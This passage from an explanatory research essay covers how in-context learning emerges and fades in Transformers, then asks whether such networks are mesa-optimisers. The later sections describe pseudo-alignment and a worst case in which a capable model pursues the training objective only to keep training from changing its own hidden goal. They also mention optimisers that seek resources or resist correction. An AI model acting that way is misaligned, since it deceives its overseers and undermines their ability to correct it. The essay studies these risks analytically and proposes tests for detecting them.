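The in-context rule is again the add-one rule. A network can learn it as a linear map from counts to predictions, which has only $V^2 = 1{,}024$ entries regardless of the number of topics. If there are enough topics, the network should therefore learn this rule first and lose it later. Single-layer transformers followed both predictions closely. Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that fading is inevitable as the training data grow, unless something limits the network or its training. They also find "memorising" misleading, because the later solution stores the topics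 rather than the documents and works on new documents about those topics.

Researchers disagree about how quickly the fading slows down as tasks are added:

| Work | What it measured | Growth with the number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Raventós and colleagues | Steps until a small network is closest to ridge regression | Roughly the square root |
| Cagnetta and Christensen | Training documents needed to specialise | In proportion |
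| Wurgaft and colleagues | Training time until memorising takes over | Faster than in proportion |
| Gibson and colleagues | Steps from generalising to memorising | Without limit, near 7,000 chains |

Some of this disagreement is only apparent, because the start of a decline and the end of a takeover are different events, and the number of distinct documents and the number of training steps are different measures. The networks also differed in capacity. Raventós and colleagues trained their small network four times as long and its threshold didn't move, but this doesn't rule out much slower fading.

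### Strategies that share parts

Gibson and colleagues describe a competition between circuits, but circuits can also help each other. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer networks without MLPs to label images of handwritten characters. Each prompt held two labelled images and a query from the same class as one of them. Each class kept the same label throughout training, so a network could either copy the label of the matching image or learn the labels of all 12,800 classes.

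To see which method a network used, Singh and colleagues swapped the two labels in the prompt. Early in training, the networks followed the swapped labels, as in-context learning requires. Later, they gave the label that the query had in training. They had learned to use stored associations to choose between the labels in the prompt. Unlike networks using ordinary recall, they did little better than chance when the right label was missing from the prompt.

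The second layer hardly changed during this switch. When Singh and colleagues put the final second layer into earlier versions of the network, those versions behaved much as before. The first layer's heads, however, stopped attending to the previous token and attended to their own position instead. The two strategies therefore share a second layer but require conflicting attention patterns in the first.

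This sharing can help in-context learning to appear. When Singh and colleagues trained new networks on data that only in-context learning could solve, the networks got stuck for a long time. They learned quickly when given a second layer from a network that had finished switching to stored associations. A second layer from a network trained only to use stored associations also worked, provided it came from the middle of that network's training.

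Singh and colleagues then found a way to stop in-context learning from fading. In-context learning has to match two different drawings of a character, which is harder than linking a drawing to a fixed label. When the prompt contained exactly the same image as the query, this disadvantage disappeared and in-context learning persisted. The same change worked in 12-layer networks. Cagnetta and Christensen's claim that fading is inevitable therefore applies only where the stored solution ends up with a lower loss, as it does in their data.

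### What makes heads form, and why so suddenly

Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, found that training data encourage in-context learning more if items occur in bursts, if many classes are rare and if the meaning of an item can change. Text has all these properties. For example, a minor politician's name may appear many times in one article and almost nowhere else, so copying it from earlier in the article helps a model more than memorising it. In most of their experiments, a network either learned from the prompt or stored the answers in its weights, but it did both when class frequencies followed a Zipfian distribution, in which a few classes are very common and most are rare.

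The suddenness has a different cause. Let $\delta$ be the strength of previous-token attention in the first layer and $\beta$ the strength of matching in the second. Neither helps much without the other, because the second layer's matching uses the previous token supplied by the first. The main benefit is therefore proportional to $\beta\delta$ when both are small. At the start, a small increase in either strength gains almost nothing, but raising both from 0.01 to 0.1 increases the benefit a hundredfold.

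Gibson and colleagues found that two weak regularities in the sequences start the process. The next symbol is slightly more likely than usual to repeat the one before the current symbol, which encourages previous-token attention. The text before a symbol also contains slightly more of the symbols that tend to precede it, which encourages matching. Once both are strong enough, the softmax makes the loss drop steeply. To test this, they scrambled the second-to-last symbol, which removes the first regularity. As predicted, $\delta$ then grew with the square of training time in a simplified network, instead of in direct proportion. But their formula for the delay doesn't apply to more sophisticated training methods.

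Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, also trace the suddenness to the softmax, but they look at how the solution changes with the amount of training data. They studied only the previous-token half of the circuit. With softmax attention, averaging over the whole sequence and copying the previous token are two separate solutions. As the data increase, the best solution jumps from averaging to copying, in one case at about 300 training sequences. With linear attention the copying pattern develops gradually, so theories that leave out the softmax can fail to predict the jump.

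A network's circuits can still change abruptly while its accuracy rises smoothly, as Minegishi and colleagues found when they gave their network several heads per layer.

For models trained on real text, Aoyama and colleagues can predict when induction heads appear. If each update uses $B$ texts of $C$ tokens, the heads begin to form after about

$$5.7\times10^5 \times B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}$$

training tokens. For 1,024 texts of 2,048 tokens, this gives roughly 820 million. Doubling the number of texts per update means that the heads need 55% more tokens but 23% fewer updates. The predictions correlated at 0.986 with the observed values in models from 50 million to 7 billion weights, and the size of the model made no significant difference.

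Aoyama and colleagues also measured how much repetition induction heads need to form. When 10% of positions held a recurring token, heads formed if the token that had followed it earlier did so again at least 30% of the time. When this happened only 10% of the time, heads never formed, however often tokens recurred. Near this boundary, fully artificial data produced heads only if token frequencies were Zipfian and the tokens fell into categories.

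### From trained chains to trained text

We can learn little about language models from these thresholds because, as Raventós and colleagues note, it is unclear how to divide a body of text into tasks and count them. The thresholds also vary widely among toy networks. When Park and colleagues made their network four times as wide, it needed 16 times as many chains before the pair-generalising rule appeared, presumably because a larger network memorises faster. With two symbols instead of ten, the rule almost never appeared, even with 2,048 chains. Park and colleagues warn that general claims about in-context learning may not hold across settings.

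Toy tasks are also equally common and unrelated to one another, whereas text contains a few very common tasks and many rare ones. A language model could therefore recognise sentiment classification from training but still have to learn an unusual code from the prompt. This is plausible because networks trained on Zipfian data both recalled trained tasks and learned new ones. If so, a language model would have no single threshold at which it switches from recalling to learning.

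Tasks in text also share parts, so recognition and learning are not always alternatives. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) presents a theory in which a model can't select a task that had no probability in training, however many examples it gets. The model may still be able to carry out the task as a series of steps it knows, although the errors of the steps add up. The theory assumes the model already has the list of steps. Finding the steps from examples alone is harder, though language models seem to do something like this in off-by-one addition.

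Whether in-context learning fades in language models depends on whether stored knowledge can eventually replace it. In the toy experiments it can, because the same chains or labels recur. But language models keep encountering unfamiliar names and facts in new documents, so copying should stay useful however long training lasts. Yang and colleagues provide a better test because they invented new word endings for every prompt. OLMo-2-7B was still getting better at combining these endings after more than a trillion training tokens.

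## Whether a Transformer that learns in context is a mesa-optimiser

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the word "mesa-optimiser". It defines an optimiser as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans, strategies or similar for ones that score high on an objective explicitly represented within the system. A mesa-optimiser is a network produced by training that is itself an optimiser. The prefix *mesa* was chosen as the opposite of *meta*.

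Because of the word "internally", whether a system counts as an optimiser depends on its structure rather than its behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. If behaviour were enough, every system would qualify, because we can always invent an objective that gives 1 to whatever the system actually does and 0 to everything else.

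Hubinger and colleagues use "searching" broadly. They count ordinary learning algorithms as optimisers because these search through possible weights and improve them. Gradient descent therefore qualifies, even though it improves a single set of weights without listing alternatives. Their notion of a search space is also broad, and seems to include the weights of a small regression model.

The requirement that the objective be explicitly represented is the least clear part of the definition. Hubinger and colleagues gave planning programs and learning algorithms as examples, but they gave no test for whether a network represents an objective. They acknowledged that there was no general and precise definition of an optimiser, and that it would be hard to tell whether a given model was one.

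### Why the inner objective matters

Training adjusts a network to score well on a base objective, such as low loss or high reward. A mesa-optimiser is a network that selects its outputs using an objective of its own, called the mesa-objective, which no programmer wrote. The mesa-objective is whatever happened to produce good scores in training, and once training ends, the base objective no longer affects what the network does.

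Suppose an agent gets a reward for reaching the door of a maze, and every door in training is red. The agent would get the same rewards in training whether its objective was to reach a door or to reach something red. In a new maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent with the second objective would navigate skilfully to a red object instead of a door. Hubinger and colleagues call this pseudo-alignment. In the worst case they considered, a capable mesa-optimiser would pursue the base objective only so that training did not change its own objective.

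They also gave a simple argument for why training might produce mesa-optimisers. Say that training can spend $P$ bits of optimisation on $N$ situations, each of which needs a different policy. Building a network that can do $x$ bits of its own optimisation costs $f(x)$, and training divides the rest among the situations. Each situation then gets

$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

If $P$ is 10,000 and $f(x) = x^2$, the best value of $x$ is $N/2$, up to a maximum of 100, where $f(x) = P$. With ten situations, the network should do only 5 bits of optimisation itself, while training contributes almost 1,000 bits to each situation. With 200 situations, the network should do all the optimisation. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions.

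The experiments on task diversity are partly consistent with this argument, since networks memorised their training tasks only when there were few. But the memorising predictor also compares candidate tasks by how well they fit the examples, so one could say that it searches too, in a smaller space.

### Can an optimiser have a fixed loss?

In their regression paper, von Oswald and colleagues wrote that trained Transformers become mesa-optimisers. They are more cautious in their later paper on dynamical systems, where they use the term to emphasise that the network acquired its algorithm through training. They call their result "a concrete toy model" of mesa-optimisation and say that more work is needed outside their controlled setting.

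In a comment on the forum post *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, davidad called the regression paper's results "strong empirical evidence that mesa-optimizers are real in practice". The argument is that gradient descent is an optimisation algorithm, and training produced a layer that performs a step of it, which reduces a particular loss. The evidence covers only the small networks in the paper, not language models.

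Another commenter, nostalgebraist, objected that differentiating any given function is very different from computing a fixed formula that happens to be the derivative of some function. The layer does the second, since it has the gradient of the squared error built in and nobody could redirect it to a different loss. Without some such requirement, nostalgebraist argued, "you can always take any program and say it's 'optimizing' some function", which is the same problem as with the bottle cap.

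The layer can only add and multiply, so it can't extract the sign of a number. A gradient step on the *absolute* error uses only the signs of the errors, so no choice of weights would let the layer carry out that step in general. In the earlier regression example, the inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the targets are 2 and 3, and the query is (1, 1). Starting from zero with a step size of 2, the layer predicts 5, whereas a step on the absolute error would give weights of (1, 1) and a prediction of 2. If the targets were 20 and 30, the layer would predict 50, but the step on the absolute error would still give 2.

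But the layer does get a new objective with every prompt. The loss is a function of the small model's weights $w$, and the examples determine its shape. If the targets are 7 and −4, the lowest point moves from (2, 3) to (7, −4). A prompt with enough suitably chosen examples can make the layer take a gradient step on *any* quadratic function of $w$ that has a minimum. This family of objectives is large, but it doesn't include the absolute error. The layer is therefore retargetable within limits, and the argument is then about how wide those limits have to be for it to count as a mesa-optimiser.

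A defender of the label can also point out that the 2019 definition doesn't mention retargetability. A short program for linear regression with the gradient formula typed in by hand would fail nostalgebraist's test, yet most programmers would say it optimises something. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Evan Hubinger said that once a model searches, the criterion it selects by has become "an objective of sorts". This supports a loose reading of "explicitly represented". On a strict reading, the layer doesn't qualify, because it calculates the error on each example but never the loss.

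The forum post described the retargetability requirement as sensible but left open where to draw the line. Would it be enough if a prompt could switch a circuit between three losses? If someone has to change a parameter inside the network instead, how much can they change before they have built a new circuit? The post suggested there might be no clear cutoff.

### Fitting data or pursuing outcomes

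A third commenter argued that the networks may well be optimisers but that most of the danger doesn't follow, because most functions are perfectly safe to optimise. The usual arguments that a powerful optimiser would seek resources or resist correction apply to one that chooses actions by their effects on the world, whereas the regression networks reduce the error of a small model on the examples in the prompt.

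One reply was that counting only systems that pursue outcomes changes the definition, since ordinary neural-network training wouldn't be an optimiser either. This is right about the definition but doesn't address the point about danger. Another reply was that, although the networks don't pursue outcomes, the results still matter for one step in the argument for risk. Sceptics had doubted that training would find an internal optimisation algorithm at all, and now it had. Whether training would favour an inner objective about the world over one about fitting data remained open.

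The second reply seems right to me, but the result supports only a limited conclusion, because a single linear layer can do nothing better than a gradient step, while a large model has many alternatives.

An objective about fit can still be wrong for the task. The networks trained on dynamical systems, for example, kept pairing every token with its neighbour on regression prompts, where this adds false examples. Like the agent that heads for red objects, they competently carried out a procedure that no longer suited the task. Von Oswald and colleagues don't describe this as misalignment. The only harm is a worse prediction, and a fixed procedure of pairing neighbours explains the error just as well as a wrong objective does.

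### Three cases

A single linear layer is a borderline case because it improves a candidate solution only once, from a fixed starting point. A deeper network that keeps reducing the same loss fits the word "search" better.

A Transformer can pick a loss to suit the prompt, as Bai and colleagues' hand-built network does when it chooses between linear and logistic regression. Such a network could work in two ways. It might contain a complete circuit for each loss and a switch between them, in which case adding a loss means adding a circuit. Or it might have one shared mechanism for updating the small model and a separate part that supplies the error signal, in which case replacing that part would make the shared mechanism reduce a different loss. The two networks could give identical answers on every prompt, so only interventions on their internal vectors could distinguish them.

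The induction head is the most awkward case. Even if we don't read it as a gradient step, it arguably fits the 2019 definition more literally than the linear layer does. Its candidates are the earlier positions, and it calculates an explicit score for each and gives the most weight to the highest-scoring one. It can even be retargeted, because if an experimenter replaces its query with the query for a different token, it searches for that token instead, while the softmax and the copying work as before.

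But every softmax attention head scores positions and favours those with the highest scores, so this reading would make nearly every Transformer a mesa-optimiser. Hubinger and colleagues can't have meant that, because they say that image classifiers are not optimisers in general, although a classifier also scores a list of labels and picks the highest. They presumably had in mind a search that does more than pick the best entry from a short list, but their definition leaves open how much more.

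| Criterion | One linear layer | Network that chooses a loss | Induction head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches | One step | Yes, if it takes several steps | Compares all earlier positions at once |
| Represents its objective | As an error formula | As several error formulas or a replaceable part | As matching scores |
| Retargetable | To other quadratic functions | Depends on the wiring | To other tokens |
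| Pursues outcomes in the world | No | No | No |

Only the last criterion has the same answer in every column. It is also the most relevant to the original worry, which is a reason to look at tasks where the model's outputs have consequences.

### Learning from rewards in the prompt

In reinforcement learning, an agent takes actions, receives rewards and learns to increase its total reward. Hubinger and colleagues thought that networks trained to carry out reinforcement learning within their own activations were the closest that research had then come to mesa-optimisers. One of their examples was RL², which uses reinforcement learning to train a network that can itself learn new tasks from rewards.

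Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, produced a similar ability through imitation alone. They ran a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm on many tasks and saved its complete history on each, from poor early attempts to good later ones. They then trained a Transformer to predict the next action in these histories, froze its weights and let it act in new tasks, with its own actions and rewards filling the prompt.

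The Transformer improved with practice. In one kind of task, it had to find an invisible key and then an invisible door in a 9 × 9 room. The training data covered fewer than 2,000 of the 6,561 possible combinations of key and door positions, but the Transformer still became nearly optimal when most of the combinations were new. In another kind of task, it chose repeatedly among ten options. Rewards were more likely on odd-numbered options in 95% of the training tasks and on even-numbered options in 95% of the test tasks. The Transformer did almost as well as the algorithm it had imitated, so it can't just have learned to prefer odd numbers.

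Two comparisons suggest that the model learned how to improve and not just how to act well. A Transformer trained only on expert behaviour failed to explore or learn in most of the tasks. When Laskin and colleagues prompted both models with a record of mediocre play, the expert-trained one stayed at roughly that level, while the other improved until it was nearly optimal. Learning worked well only when the prompt was long enough to hold two to four attempts at the task.

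This is much closer to pursuing outcomes than regression is, but the Transformer's training never rewarded it for getting rewards. It may have acquired an objective like "get more reward", or it may predict what a learner would do next, given the record so far. When Laskin and colleagues kept only every tenth attempt in the training histories, so that the recorded learner seemed to improve faster, the Transformer learned a faster method too, which fits the second explanation rather well. Its speed of improvement apparently came at least partly from the data. The evidence is also all behavioural, and by the 2019 definition behaviour can't show that a system is an optimiser.

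### Temporal-difference signals inside Llama

A common method in reinforcement learning is temporal-difference (TD) learning. The learner keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total future reward from taking action $a$ in situation $s$. After receiving a reward $r$ and arriving in situation $s'$, it calculates an error and corrects the estimate:

$$\delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a), \qquad Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\delta$$

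Here $\gamma$ is the weight on later rewards and $\alpha$ is the step size. Suppose going right gives no immediate reward but leads to a room where the best choice is worth 10. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and an initial estimate of 0, the first error is 9, and the estimate rises to 4.5 after one update and 6.75 after two. A learner that counted only immediate rewards would never learn that going right is worthwhile. The update resembles a gradient step in regression, except that the target includes the learner's own estimate of later rewards.

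In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) cite work by Wang and colleagues in which linear Transformers learned temporal-difference (TD) methods when trained on reinforcement-learning problems. Demircan's team looked for TD errors in Llama 3 70B, a language model pretrained to predict text.

In their first task, Llama chose left or right twice, and only the second choice earned a reward. Over 30 rounds it did better than chance and often found the best route, while the 8-billion-weight version did not. A TD learner predicted Llama's choices better than a learner with $\gamma = 0$, and much better than a rule that repeats past actions.

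To look inside the model, they used sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rebuild a model's internal vectors from a few active features at a time. They searched for features that rose and fell with the TD error, then set those features to zero:

| Task | Correlation with the TD error | Effect of removing the features |
|---|---|---|
| Choose left or right to earn rewards | 0.58 | Earned less, and behaved less like a TD learner |
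| Predict the moves of a TD learner on a 5 × 5 grid | At least 0.75 for each of four features | Predicted the moves less accurately |
| Predict the next step of a random walk, with no rewards | 0.60 | Accuracy fell from 24.3% to 18.9% |

In the first two tasks, removing the features least correlated with the TD error did little or no such damage. This is causal evidence from a real language model, so it is more relevant than most results on small networks. But a correlation of 0.58 accounts for only about a third of the variation, and Demircan and colleagues picked the best match from many features. They also trained separate autoencoders for each task, studied only one model in this detail and didn't find the circuit that calculates the errors.

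The random walk had no rewards, but TD learning can also estimate which places a walk is likely to visit later, and the features matched the errors in those estimates. A simpler measure of surprise at the next step reached a correlation of only 0.18. A TD signal therefore doesn't show that a model pursues reward. TD learning may just be a good way to predict sequences, in which case Llama is again fitting data. Even in the first task, the instruction to maximise reward came from the prompt.

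### Which disagreements an experiment could settle

Whether to call a layer with one fixed loss an optimiser is a question about words. Both sides agree on what the layer calculates, so measuring it further wouldn't settle the disagreement. Whether "optimiser" should cover only systems that pursue outcomes is also a question about words.

Experiments could test whether larger models contain a retargetable optimiser. Suppose a prompt asks for the best single estimate of the numbers 1, 1 and 10. Minimising the squared error gives the mean, 4, and minimising the absolute error gives the median, 1. If a model answers 4, researchers could look for the part that supplies the error signal and change only that part, from squared to absolute error. If the model then answered 1, and the same change gave similar results on other lists, that would be good evidence that the rest of the network is a mechanism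 for reducing whatever error it receives.

The simplest test for Llama would be to ask it to *minimise* the reward. If its choices reversed but the same TD features appeared, the learning would be separate from the goal, which would come from the prompt.

Researchers could test whether a Transformer trained by algorithm distillation pursues reward or imitates a learner by training it only on histories that end while performance is still mediocre. The histories that Laskin and colleagues used ran until the original algorithm had learned the task, so a model would be expected to perform well whether it was imitating or pursuing reward. If a model trained on the shortened histories reliably improved beyond the mediocre level, it would be hard to explain as an imitator.

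None of these tests addresses Hubinger and colleagues' main worry, that training could fix an objective inside the model that differs from the intended one. To test for this, one could put a red marker on the rewarded location in every training history, then move the marker somewhere else in the test. A model that learns from rewards should soon stop visiting the marker. If it kept finding efficient new routes to the marker after many unrewarded visits, that would be evidence of a wrong inner objective, and a reason to look inside the network for a search process that produces those routes.
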